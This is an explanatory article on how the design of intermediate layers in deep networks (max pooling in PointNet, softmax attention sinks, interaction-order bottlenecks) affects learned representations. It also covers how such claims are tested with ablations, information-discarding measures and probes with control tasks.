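# How the design of intermediate layers affects what deep networks represent, and how such claims are tested

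## Layers, representations and claims about design

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a series of steps called layers. Every layer between the input and the final output is an intermediate layer, and the numbers it produces for a given input are the network's representation of that input at that stage. Engineers often explain a new design for an intermediate layer by its effect on the representation. They might say that the representation takes in more context, or that it stays the same whichever way an object is facing. But a new layer can raise accuracy for unrelated reasons, such as adding parameters, so a claim about representations needs evidence beyond a gain in accuracy.

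### What shapes a representation

In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. The whole layer's output is y = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of such layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

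A layer's activations are its outputs. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the input (1, 3) gives −0.5 and the input (1, 4) gives −1.5, and ReLU turns both into 0. Later layers can't distinguish the two inputs using this neuron alone, so whether the network can still distinguish them depends on the other neurons.

The architecture is the fixed form of the computation, including the number of layers, their kind and width, and what connects to what. The weights are numbers learned during training. As *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) explains, the architecture, the weights and the nonlinear function together determine which function the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights. A training algorithm repeatedly feeds in examples, scores the outputs with an objective, or loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that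 improves the score. The data and objective therefore affect the representation through the weights. The architecture affects it both by limiting which functions any weights could produce and by influencing which weights training arrives at.

Suppose two copies of one architecture learn from the same photographs of cars, one to identify the car model and the other to estimate the camera angle. Only the first can discard the angle without doing its task worse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of networks: people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The starting weights matter as well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) treats them as a separate source of inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes training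 favour one solution over another. Networks from different research groups tend to differ in several of these factors, so a difference between their representations does not by itself show that the architecture is responsible.

### The building blocks

A convolution slides a small filter across the input and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. On a grey-scale image of 100 × 100 pixels, a neuron connected to every pixel needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 × 5 filter needs 25 for the whole image. Each filter produces its own map of activations, called a channel. An activation's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it through the convolutions. Receptive fields grow with depth. For example, two stacked filters of width three cover five positions.

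Pooling merges several activations into one, usually by taking their maximum or average. Max pooling over 2 × 2 squares keeps the largest of the four activations in each square and discards its position within the square. Global pooling does the same across all positions at once.

A normalization layer rescales activations to a standard size. It computes z = γ(x − m)/s + β, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of some set of activations, and γ and β are learned during training. Designs differ mainly in which activations they use to compute m and s, and Tian (2026) sorts them by this choice in *Beyond receptive fields*. The normalization in transformers uses the activations at a single position. Group and instance normalization can use all positions of the current input, in which case every output depends on every position. Batch normalization computes m and s over many examples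 during training and uses stored averages afterwards.

A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, use these connections throughout. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each block takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Leaving out normalization, Barez and colleagues write one transformer layer as h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). A token's vector therefore equals its starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, which lets researchers ask what each block contributed.

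Attention, the "Attn" step, moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Token A's score for token B is the dot product of A's query and B's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns A's scores for all the tokens into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and another learned matrix maps the result back into A's residual stream. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

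The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the vector h at each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ typically makes the vector much longer, and W₂ returns it to its original length.

Some networks take as input a set of 3D points on the surface of an object. A set of n points can be listed in n! orders, all of which describe the same object. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) runs the same small network on every point, which gives each point K numbers, and then takes the maximum of each of the K numbers across all points, so the result does not depend on their order. Later designs also describe each point using the points closest to it.

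### What a design can express, what it forces, and what training finds

PointNet helps separate three claims that people often conflate. The first is that a design can express something, which means that some setting of its weights does it. Qi and colleagues prove that PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set to any accuracy, provided K is large enough. They prove this by dividing space into equal cells and turning the cloud into a grid, but they note that networks learn a different strategy in practice.

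A design forces a property if the network has it under every setting of its weights, whether trained or not. PointNet's output cannot depend on the order of the points, because the network combines them by taking maxima, which don't depend on order. The output is also determined by at most K points, where K is the number of maxima. Each maximum comes from some point, and as long as one such point remains for each maximum, deleting all the others changes nothing. With K = 100, at most 100 points determine the output for a cloud of 10,000.

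Qi and colleagues describe trained PointNets whose key points roughly follow the skeleton of the object. The architecture limits the number of key points but does not require them to follow a skeleton. That pattern comes from training, and the points might lie elsewhere with other data or another objective.

Different claims about a design need different evidence. One set of weights that computes a function is enough to show that the design can express it, and one set that lacks a property is enough to refute the claim that the design forces that property. Claims about training need either a theory of training or actual training runs, preferably several, and they hold for the data, objective and training method in question. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that theoretical predictions that a task is easy for transformers tend to rest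 on hand-built constructions, which training is not guaranteed to find. A network may also fail to learn a task that some setting of its weights would solve.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which leave every solution available but prefer some of them. A convolutional network has a restriction bias because it must use the same filter everywhere. Wilson's example of a soft bias is a fully connected network trained with a penalty that grows as its weights depart from the pattern a convolution would impose. If the penalty is mild and other weights fit the data better, training can still settle on weights that no convolutional network could have. The claim that a layer "encourages" some property is presumably a claim about a soft bias, and a proof about the layer's form is not enough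 to support it.

### Making a claim testable

A design hypothesis is the claim that a stated change to a layer changes a stated property of the representation, under stated conditions. To test one, a researcher has to name the component that changes, the property to measure, the network to compare with, everything that stays fixed, and a result that would refute the claim. The last is most often missing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to supply it, using the statement that feature-selective neurons (neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves) are "the foundation" of a network's function. It is unclear what would count against that statement. In their strong version, switching off curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also give a rival prediction for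 the case where networks depend more on patterns spread across many neurons.

The claim that "multi-scale features make the network more robust", from work on 3D points, doesn't specify which features are meant, what the network is more robust to, or which network it is compared with. The features could come from a layer that describes each point from four neighbourhoods of different sizes and joins the four descriptions end to end. Robustness could be measured with a method from *Verifiability and Predictability* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2019), by searching for the smallest shift of the points that makes the network output a particular wrong label and averaging the size of that shift over all the wrong labels. A larger average means a more robust network.

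Cutting the comparison network's layer down to one neighbourhood also removes parameters, which could itself reduce robustness. A fairer comparison keeps all four branches and gives them the same neighbourhood size, so that only the variety of scales differs, while depth, parameter count, data, objective, training schedule and search procedure stay fixed. Repeating this for each of the four sizes would guard against choosing a single size that makes the comparison network unusually weak. The hypothesis is now that, in a point-cloud classifier of this form, using four neighbourhood sizes instead of one raises the average smallest label-changing shift by more than that average varies between training runs. If the average stays level or falls, the hypothesis is false under these conditions.

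Even this version can mislead, because the search finds a small shift but not necessarily the smallest, so a network may look robust only because the search works badly on it. The measure is also based on the label, which is the network's final output. Testing whether the multi-scale layer's own features are steadier requires measuring how far those features move when the points do.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends a general check called severe testing, in which researchers ask how likely their method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. They can find out by trying the method on systems whose design they already know. Tian builds a related safeguard into the experiments. The models in each comparison differ in exactly one way, and the theory behind them predicts in advance the cases where the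 effect should not appear.

### Two kinds of ablation

Ablation means removing a component to find out what it does. In a retrained ablation, the researcher removes or replaces the component, retrains the network from scratch, and compares it with the original. In an activation ablation, the researcher switches the component off in a trained network and changes nothing else. Tian points out that both procedures are called ablation in practice, although they answer different questions.

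A retrained ablation measures how much a component adds to what training can achieve. If another part of the architecture can do the same job, the new network may learn to use it, and the measured drop in performance will be small. An activation ablation measures how much one particular trained network depends on the component. The other parts of that network were trained with the component present and are not retrained after it is removed. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that switching off neurons in a trained network cannot establish whether networks need to learn such neurons.

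Activation ablation also requires choosing a value to replace the component's output, because the rest of the network still needs that input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) requires that the substitute carry no information about the current input. Zero and the component's average output over many inputs both meet that condition, but they can give different results. A poor substitute can conflict with what the remaining components encode and put the network into a state that no training example produced. The measured damage then includes the effect of that conflict as well as the effect of the missing information.

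The retrained version is usually the right test of a design hypothesis, which is a claim about what a design leads training to produce. It also takes much more compute, at least for large language models, because each comparison requires another full training run. Activation ablation suits the narrower task of explaining how one existing network produces its output.

### From hypothesis to revision

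Shen and colleagues arranged these steps into a cycle for point-cloud networks, and the same order works for other kinds of network. The researcher starts from a hunch, often the observation that a network with an unusual component also has an unusual property, and turns it into a hypothesis. The researcher then measures the property. To verify the hypothesis, they compare the network with and without the component. In the revision step, they add the component to other networks that lack it and check whether the property changes as predicted.

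Revising a network's design both applies a hypothesis and tests it. Removing a component shows its effect in combination with the parts around it, and adding it elsewhere shows whether the effect depends on those parts. If the prediction fails in a new network, the researcher has to narrow the conditions in the hypothesis or give it up. Even a confirmed effect may not be an improvement. For example, a network made robust to rotation by ignoring orientation altogether will have trouble telling a 6 from a 9.

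## What mathematics predicts from the form of a layer

Researchers can derive some claims about a representation from a layer's formula before training a network. But these derivations often assume a simpler network or task than the ones people use, so their conclusions may not hold in practice.

### Max pooling and critical points

PointNet runs a small network h on every point x_i and takes the maximum of each of h's K outputs over all the points, which gives a pooled feature u with entries u_k = max_i h_k(x_i). A maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so reordering the points never changes u (permutation invariance). Each maximum is also the value at some point, so at most K points determine u.

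If K = 2 and h maps four points to the pairs A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.2, 0.7), C = (0.5, 0.6) and D = (0.3, 0.3), the pooled feature is (0.9, 0.7). A and B alone determine it, and Qi and colleagues call such points the critical set. Their proof also implies that adding a point leaves the pooled feature unchanged if the point's first number is at most 0.9 and its second at most 0.7. Every cloud made of A, B and any number of such points therefore has the same pooled feature, and every later layer gives the same output for all of these clouds.

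This predicts that the network will tolerate missing points, and it does. When Qi and colleagues deleted half of the 1,024 points in each test object, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points if they chose them at random and by 2.4 if they kept the remaining points well spread out. In a separate comparison, losing half the points reduced the accuracy of VoxNet, which first converts the cloud into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid, from 86.3% to 46.0%.

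The theorem does not fully explain why the network tolerates random deletion. K and the number of input points were both 1,024, so the bound allows every point to be critical. Random deletion also removes critical points, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The network probably tolerates deletion because a few points supply many of the maxima, and because a deleted point usually has a neighbour with similar values of h. The first reason depends on training, and the second on h being continuous and the points being dense.

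The bound also assumes that h is applied to each point separately. The full PointNet first aligns the cloud using a matrix that a smaller network computes from all the points. That network has its own max pooling, so the output still does not depend on the order of the points, but it can depend on the points critical for the alignment as well as the K critical for the main feature. In later designs that compute each point's features using its neighbours, deleting one point can change the features of several others.

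A critical point also isn't necessarily important to the prediction. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) compares ways of choosing which points to delete to damage a network's predictions. Repeatedly deleting the points that supply the most maxima does less damage than deleting points by a saliency score, which estimates each point's effect on the prediction. This makes sense because the number of maxima a point supplies doesn't measure how heavily later layers rely on them, and when the point is deleted, the next-highest value replaces each maximum it supplied.

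The points that max pooling ignores may still carry useful information. *Why Discard if You Can Recycle* (2022) proposes pooling the leftover features again because the network has already used most of its computation on them. *ToThePoint* (2023), which builds on that work, reports that recycling these features improves performance.

Other ways of pooling ignore order too. Qi and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks with different pooling steps and got 87.1% accuracy with the maximum, 83.8% with the average and 83.0% with an attention-weighted sum. An average has no critical set, because every point contributes to it. A maximum doesn't depend on how many times a value occurs. The lists (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) therefore give the same maxima for every h and every K, but their averages are 1/3 and 2/3. Any PointNet used to approximate the average must be wrong by at least 1/6 on one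 of them.

This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' theorem that PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set, because the average is not continuous in the theorem's sense. Qi and colleagues measure the distance between point clouds by the Hausdorff distance, under which two clouds are close if every point of each lies near some point of the other. The two lists are at distance zero by this measure, yet their averages differ. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) gives the more general result that, if sets can be of any size, the only functions that both PointNet and its averaging counterpart can approximate uniformly are constants.

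Summing also limits what a network can represent if the total has too few dimensions. In *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) study Deep Sets, a design that sums the features of a set's elements and passes the total to a second network. They prove that for sets of M real numbers, the total needs M dimensions to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function, and that M is enough. With one dimension fewer, even the best possible network has a worst-case error on some functions at least as large as that of always outputting zero.

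These results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, which may differ from what it learns in training. Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of judging whether ingredients go together. The first network in Deep Sets processes one ingredient at a time, so it can't detect that garlic clashes with vanilla. The second network could compute this from the sum of the first network's outputs, but nothing in the design makes this easier, and training has to find the whole solution.

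### Softmax attention and the need for a sink

An attention head compares pairs of tokens to set its softmax weights. Because these weights add up to one, the head's output before the final matrix is a weighted average of the tokens' values. If every value a head can draw on is between 2 and 4, so is the average. To output something close to zero, the head has to put nearly all its weight on a token whose value is near zero, unless the other values happen to cancel. Cancellation depends on the content of the text, so it is an unreliable way to produce a near-zero output by default.

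An attention sink is a token, often the marker that begins the sequence, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) points to two attention heads that other researchers found in language models. One, in Gemma 7B, becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code and dormant on ordinary text.

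Ran-Milo turns this behaviour into a task. Each sequence has a start marker, one trigger token at a random position and ordinary tokens everywhere else. All tokens except the marker carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker. At every other position it must output zero.

A three-token example shows the difficulty. Suppose the start marker has value 0, the second token 4 and the third 2. The output at the third token should be 0 if that token is ordinary and 3 if it is the trigger. ReLU attention, the alternative in the table, replaces each negative score with zero and divides the scores by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker, so its weights don't have to add up to one.

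| Third token | Attention and scores for the three tokens | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax: 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary | Softmax: 3, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary | Softmax: 8, 0, 0 | 0.9993, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Trigger | Softmax: −8, 0, 0 | 0.0002, 0.4999, 0.4999 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary | ReLU: 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | ReLU: 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |

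With softmax, the error at a non-trigger position shrinks only as the attention weight on the start marker approaches one. Ran-Milo proves this for every single-layer softmax model that solves the task. For any ε, δ > 0, there is an error level η such that, if the model's worst-case error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ it puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start marker at every non-trigger position.

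The proof rules out cancellation by looking at short sequences. At the first position the model can attend only to the marker, so the marker's contribution must be near zero. At the second position, if that token is ordinary, the output is the token's weight times its contribution, plus a near-zero term from the marker. The product must be near zero, so either the weight is small or the value matrix has shrunk the token to almost nothing. The argument extends to longer sequences because adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of those already there.

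If the model takes the second route and shrinks some ordinary tokens instead of withholding weight from them, there are two tokens with clearly different content that both contribute almost nothing. When each is placed before the same trigger, the correct averages differ, but the only sizable contribution comes from the trigger, so the two outputs can differ only along one fixed direction. With at least two content coordinates, Ran-Milo can choose tokens whose averages differ in another direction, so the model must get one of the averages wrong.

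The result is weaker for models with several layers. When the trigger comes third or later in the sequence, at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position, again with high probability, but it is not known which layer. By contrast, a single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no attention on the marker at non-trigger positions.

These theorems concern every setting of the weights that solves the task. The architecture and the task together force a sink, however the model was trained. The architecture alone does not, since an untrained softmax layer need not have one. Softmax matters here because its weights have a fixed total and adding a token never raises another token's weight. Ran-Milo's argument extends to any attention with those two properties, but not to gated attention, which can scale a head's output down directly.

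The models in the proofs are simpler than real transformers, with a single head per layer and no feed-forward blocks or residual connections. A feed-forward block might remove a head's unwanted output afterwards, in which case the head would not need to suppress it. Ran-Milo's experiments include somewhat more realistic models. Single-layer softmax models, trained on sequences of 16 tokens, put nearly all their attention on the marker at every non-trigger position, while ReLU models put almost none on it. With several heads per layer and residual connections, two-layer softmax models had sinks in all their heads. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, at least one head put almost no attention on the marker, while others had clear sinks.

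None of this shows that a given sink in a language model exists because its head performs a trigger task. Establishing that requires removing the sinks from language models and checking what else changes.

### Interaction order and the bottleneck in the middle

The clash between garlic and vanilla is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on whether another is present. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) measure how strongly networks use interactions and how much surrounding input those interactions involve. They divide an image into 16 × 16 patches and treat each patch as one variable. For a set of patches S, v(S) is the network's score for the correct class when all patches outside S are replaced with average pixel values.

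For two variables i and j and a context S that contains neither, the interaction is

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

If the context alone scores 1.0, adding i gives 1.5, adding j gives 1.2 and adding both gives 2.4, the interaction Δv is 2.4 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.7. The m-th order interaction I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δv for the pair over all contexts in which m other variables are visible. Low orders therefore describe how two patches work together when little else of the image is visible, and high orders describe how they work together when the image is nearly complete.

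For each pair among n variables, there are C(n − 2, m) possible contexts of size m. For n = 20, there are 18 contexts at m = 1, 48,620 at m = 9, and 18 at m = 17. Deng and colleagues use these counts to predict which orders a network will learn. The score for the full input splits exactly into a constant, the effect of each variable alone, and a weighted sum of all pairwise interactions at all orders. The weight for order m is (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Each training step follows the gradient of the score, so it splits the same way.

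The gradient of an m-th order interaction is an average over all its contexts. Deng and colleagues assume that the gradients from individual pairs and contexts average to zero. They then largely cancel, and the typical size of what remains falls as one over the square root of the number of contexts. Together with the weight above, the learning signal for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m).

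For n = 20, the signal is about 94 times as strong at m = 1 as at m = 9, and about 10 times as strong at m = 17 as at m = 9. Networks should therefore learn interactions with low or high m and neglect those in between. The formula has no term for convolution, attention or pooling, so the prediction is the same for every kind of layer.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in convolutional networks, vision and language transformers, five point-cloud networks including PointNet, and multi-layer perceptrons trained on tabular data. They average the absolute size of the interactions at each order and divide by the average over all orders. The resulting curve is U-shaped, high below about 0.1n and above about 0.9n and low around 0.5n.

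They also change the curve on purpose by adding two training losses. Both use the difference between the network's scores on a set of visible patches and its rescaled scores on a smaller subset of them. One loss trains the network to classify from this difference, which strengthens interactions in the chosen range of orders. The other makes predictions from the difference as uncertain as possible, which weakens those interactions.

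Networks with very different curves can be about equally accurate. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the VGG-16 network reached 90.5% accuracy with normal training, and between 90.0% and 90.8% with losses that favoured low, middle or high orders. So middle orders can support classification well, even if normal training leaves them weak. Other properties changed much more. An eight-layer perceptron trained normally on census data classified 39.3% of inputs correctly under an attack that perturbs inputs to cause errors. The figure was 44.7% for the version trained to favour low orders, 18.1% for middle orders and 2.0% for high orders. But the losses also train the networks on partly masked inputs, so the networks differ in more than interaction order.

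The theory behind the curve is less well supported than the measurements. If the gradients from different contexts share a common direction, their average doesn't shrink towards zero, however many contexts are averaged. The square-root rule also requires the gradients to be uncorrelated, which is doubtful when two contexts of nine variables out of 18 share half their members on average. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, call the assumption about gradients flawed and argue that the gradients' distribution depends on the data and the architecture.

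Wu and colleagues also object that the formula predicts too strong an effect for large n. With 256 patches, the signal for middle-order interactions would be more than 10³⁷ times weaker than at order zero, and even at the highest order it would be 255 times weaker. Networks could then learn almost nothing except low-order interactions, yet they do well on tasks that need more context, such as predicting how proteins dock. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n in the formula with a smaller number, arguing that a network's features are redundant. This may be reasonable, but the match is weak evidence for the mechanism because n can be adjusted to fit the curves.

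A more serious problem is that the U-shape can be present before training. Wu and colleagues found it in untrained versions of the convolutional network ResNet and of MLP-Mixer, a perceptron-based design that mixes information from all patches, and training changed it little. A weak learning signal therefore can't have produced the pattern in these networks. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern in convolutional networks to their small filters, but this can't be the whole explanation either, since MLP-Mixer starts with a similar curve.

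Masking could also contribute. An image with half its patches replaced by an average colour is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the network's score for it may mean little. Wu and colleagues make this objection to the additional losses, but it applies equally to the measurements, because every v(S) except the score for the full image comes from a masked input.

Graph neural networks, which pass information along connections between items such as the atoms of a molecule, don't fit the supposedly universal pattern. Wu and colleagues measured two of them before and after training. On one set of small molecules, interactions in the untrained networks were mostly of low order, at or below 0.3n. After training, one network, EGNN, had its strongest interactions between 0.5n and 0.8n, the range that is hardest to learn according to the theory. They connect this to functional groups, the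 medium-sized clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. They include the pair in the order and delete atoms instead of masking them, so their curves are not exactly comparable with those for images.

The design of the connections seems to matter. EGNN linked each atom to its eight nearest neighbours, and its interactions tended to concentrate near order eight. Molformer, which links every atom to every other, was less constrained. Wu and colleagues then let the number of neighbours change during training, moving it towards whichever order was growing fastest. This cut EGNN's average error over three runs from 1.39 to 0.89 on a task that involved predicting the energy of a system of particles, so the original connections were a poor choice for that task. But changing the connections also changes how information travels through the network, which could lower the error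 regardless of any change in the interactions.

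## Measuring what a layer keeps and what it discards

Deng and colleagues' interaction measurements use a network's final score, so they can't show which layers discard information. To find out what one layer does, researchers have to measure that layer's features, and the result can depend heavily on how they measure them.

### Information discarding

If part of an input can change a lot before a layer's features change noticeably, those features hold little information about that part. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a numerical measure in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to point clouds.

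Let X be a point cloud and f = h(X) the features that a layer produces for it. The method adds random noise to every point, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ_i for point i. The noisy cloud X′ gives features h(X′). The method then finds the largest noise that keeps the average squared distance between h(X′) and f within a tolerance ε. "Largest" means having the highest entropy, which measures how uncertain a random quantity is. A Gaussian has entropy log σ + ½ log(2πe), using natural logarithms, and the entropies of independent noises add up. The task is therefore to maximise

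Σ H_i, with H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe), subject to E‖h(X′) − f‖² ≤ ε.

H_i is the information discarding of point i, and the sum is the total for the layer.

Suppose a layer computes a single feature, f = x₁ + 8x₂, from two points with one coordinate each. Independent noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ changes f by a mean squared amount of σ₁² + 64σ₂². For a fixed total, log σ₁ + log σ₂ is highest when the two terms are equal, so each equals half the tolerance ε. If ε = 0.0128, each term is 0.0064, which gives σ₁ = 0.08 and σ₂ = 0.01. Since ½ log(2πe) is about 1.42, H₁ is about −1.11 and H₂ about −3.19. H₂ is lower, so the second point matters more to the feature. Both values are negative only because the noise is narrow in the units of the coordinates, and only the difference between them matters.

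A real layer has no such neat solution, so Ma and colleagues find the σ_i by gradient descent on the loss

E‖h(X′) − f‖²/δ² − λ Σ H_i.

The first term penalises changes in the features and the second rewards noise. The number δ² is how much the features change under small, fixed noise. Ma and colleagues adjust λ until the features change by about 1.5 times δ², and Shen and colleagues aim for about twice δ².

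Tying the tolerance to δ² makes layers comparable even if their activations differ in size. Ma and colleagues checked this on an image network by dividing one layer's weights by four and multiplying the next layer's by four, which left the output unchanged. Measured information discarding also stayed the same, while the values from existing visualisation methods changed in size. They also damaged residual networks by inserting a block that squeezed the features through eight channels, with no residual connection around it. The damaged networks usually discarded more information, especially at the inserted block. This tested the measure on a flaw whose location was known in advance, although the flaw was rather crude.

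High discarding isn't necessarily bad, since a classifier should discard the background, and features that tolerate a lot of noise may be more robust. Low discarding also doesn't mean that the input can be recovered. If a feature is the sum of all the pixels, every pixel affects it, but the total isn't enough to work out any single pixel. Conversely, a layer may ignore a pixel whose colour is easy to guess from its neighbours. Ma and colleagues therefore define a second measure, reconstruction uncertainty. They train a decoder to rebuild the input from the features and compute an entropy from its errors.

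### The other point-cloud metrics

Shen and colleagues derive three more metrics from the noise and add the label-changing shift from the earlier robustness example. In the table, N(i) is the set of 16 points nearest to point i, C gives the predicted label, and Δ is a shift of the points.

| Metric | Definition | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Information discarding | Σ H_i | The features tolerate more noise |
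| Information concentration | Average H_i over background points minus average H_i over object points | The features depend more on the object than on the background |
| Rotation non-robustness | Average of JSD(δ₁‖δ₂) over pairs of rotations | Different points matter in different orientations |
| Adversarial robustness | Smallest ‖Δ‖₂ for which C(X + Δ) is a chosen wrong label, averaged over all wrong labels | Changing the label takes a larger shift |
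| Neighbourhood inconsistency | Average over i of the highest H_j minus the lowest H_j within N(i) | Nearby points differ more in importance |

Measuring information concentration requires a background, which most point-cloud datasets lack. Shen and colleagues added one by placing 500 points from other kinds of objects near each object.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two probability distributions are. If M is the average of P and Q, then JSD(P‖Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Here P and Q are the noise distributions the method finds for the same object in two orientations. The metric therefore compares which points matter, and a network could score well while giving the two orientations different labels. JSD cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, yet the reported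 averages on the main dataset run from about 3.6 to 9.5. These values are presumably sums over many points or a result of the approximation used, so they are useful only for comparing networks.

Neighbourhood inconsistency assumes that adjacent points usually have similar surroundings and should matter about equally. Max pooling can violate this assumption by selecting one point and discarding its neighbour. A high inconsistency value may therefore come from the pooling step and doesn't necessarily mean that the network classifies badly.

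### What the noise measure assumes

The method adds noise to each point independently, so it can miss changes that involve many points at once. If a feature is x₁ − x₂, moving both points by the same amount has no effect on it, but independent noise does. Similarly, H_i would not show that a network tolerates any shift of the whole object. Shen, Ren and colleagues later proposed separate measures of sensitivity to rotation, translation, scale and local structure in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (2021).

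If a point has no effect on the features, as happens when max pooling ignores it, its noise can grow without limit. Shen and colleagues therefore cap σ at 0.08, which makes −1.11 the highest possible H_i. A point that the layer ignores gets the same value as one that tolerates noise of exactly 0.08. Raising the cap would increase the totals most for networks with many points at the cap, and could change which network appears to discard more.

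The choice of tolerance, ε, can also affect how points rank. In the two-point example, a larger ε multiplies both σ values by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same until one point reaches the cap. In a nonlinear layer, wider noise can reach inputs for which the layer behaves differently, which may change the ranking. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds at several tolerances.

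In point-cloud networks that use each point's nearest neighbours, noise changes which points those neighbours are. Shen and colleagues keep the original neighbourhoods when they compute the noisy features. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out one way that moving a point affects the real network.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers can add noise to find which parts of the input a layer depends on, but they can't use it to determine whether the layer's activations encode a property such as a word's part of speech. To test that, they train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations, without changing the network itself.

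A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the property, but the probe may be doing most of the computation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

One way to check whether a probe is memorising is to give it a control task that only memorisation can solve. For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so a probe that does well must be identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues write that low selectivity leaves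 open whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The untrained version in the table passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights.

| Probe | Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
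| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but can memorise far more, so its small lead is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's layer 1 gives higher accuracy and layer 2 higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from layer 1, which helps the probes guess the part of speech. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 would also seem to have learned almost nothing from training, since the untrained network does nearly as well.

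The simplest probe is not necessarily the best. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, while a simpler, bilinear probe reached 89.0%. Some of the information may be present in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract.

Control tasks also have a weakness. Their random tags depend on word identity, which the representation contains, so control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can read word identity as well as on how much it can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers to a random task. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

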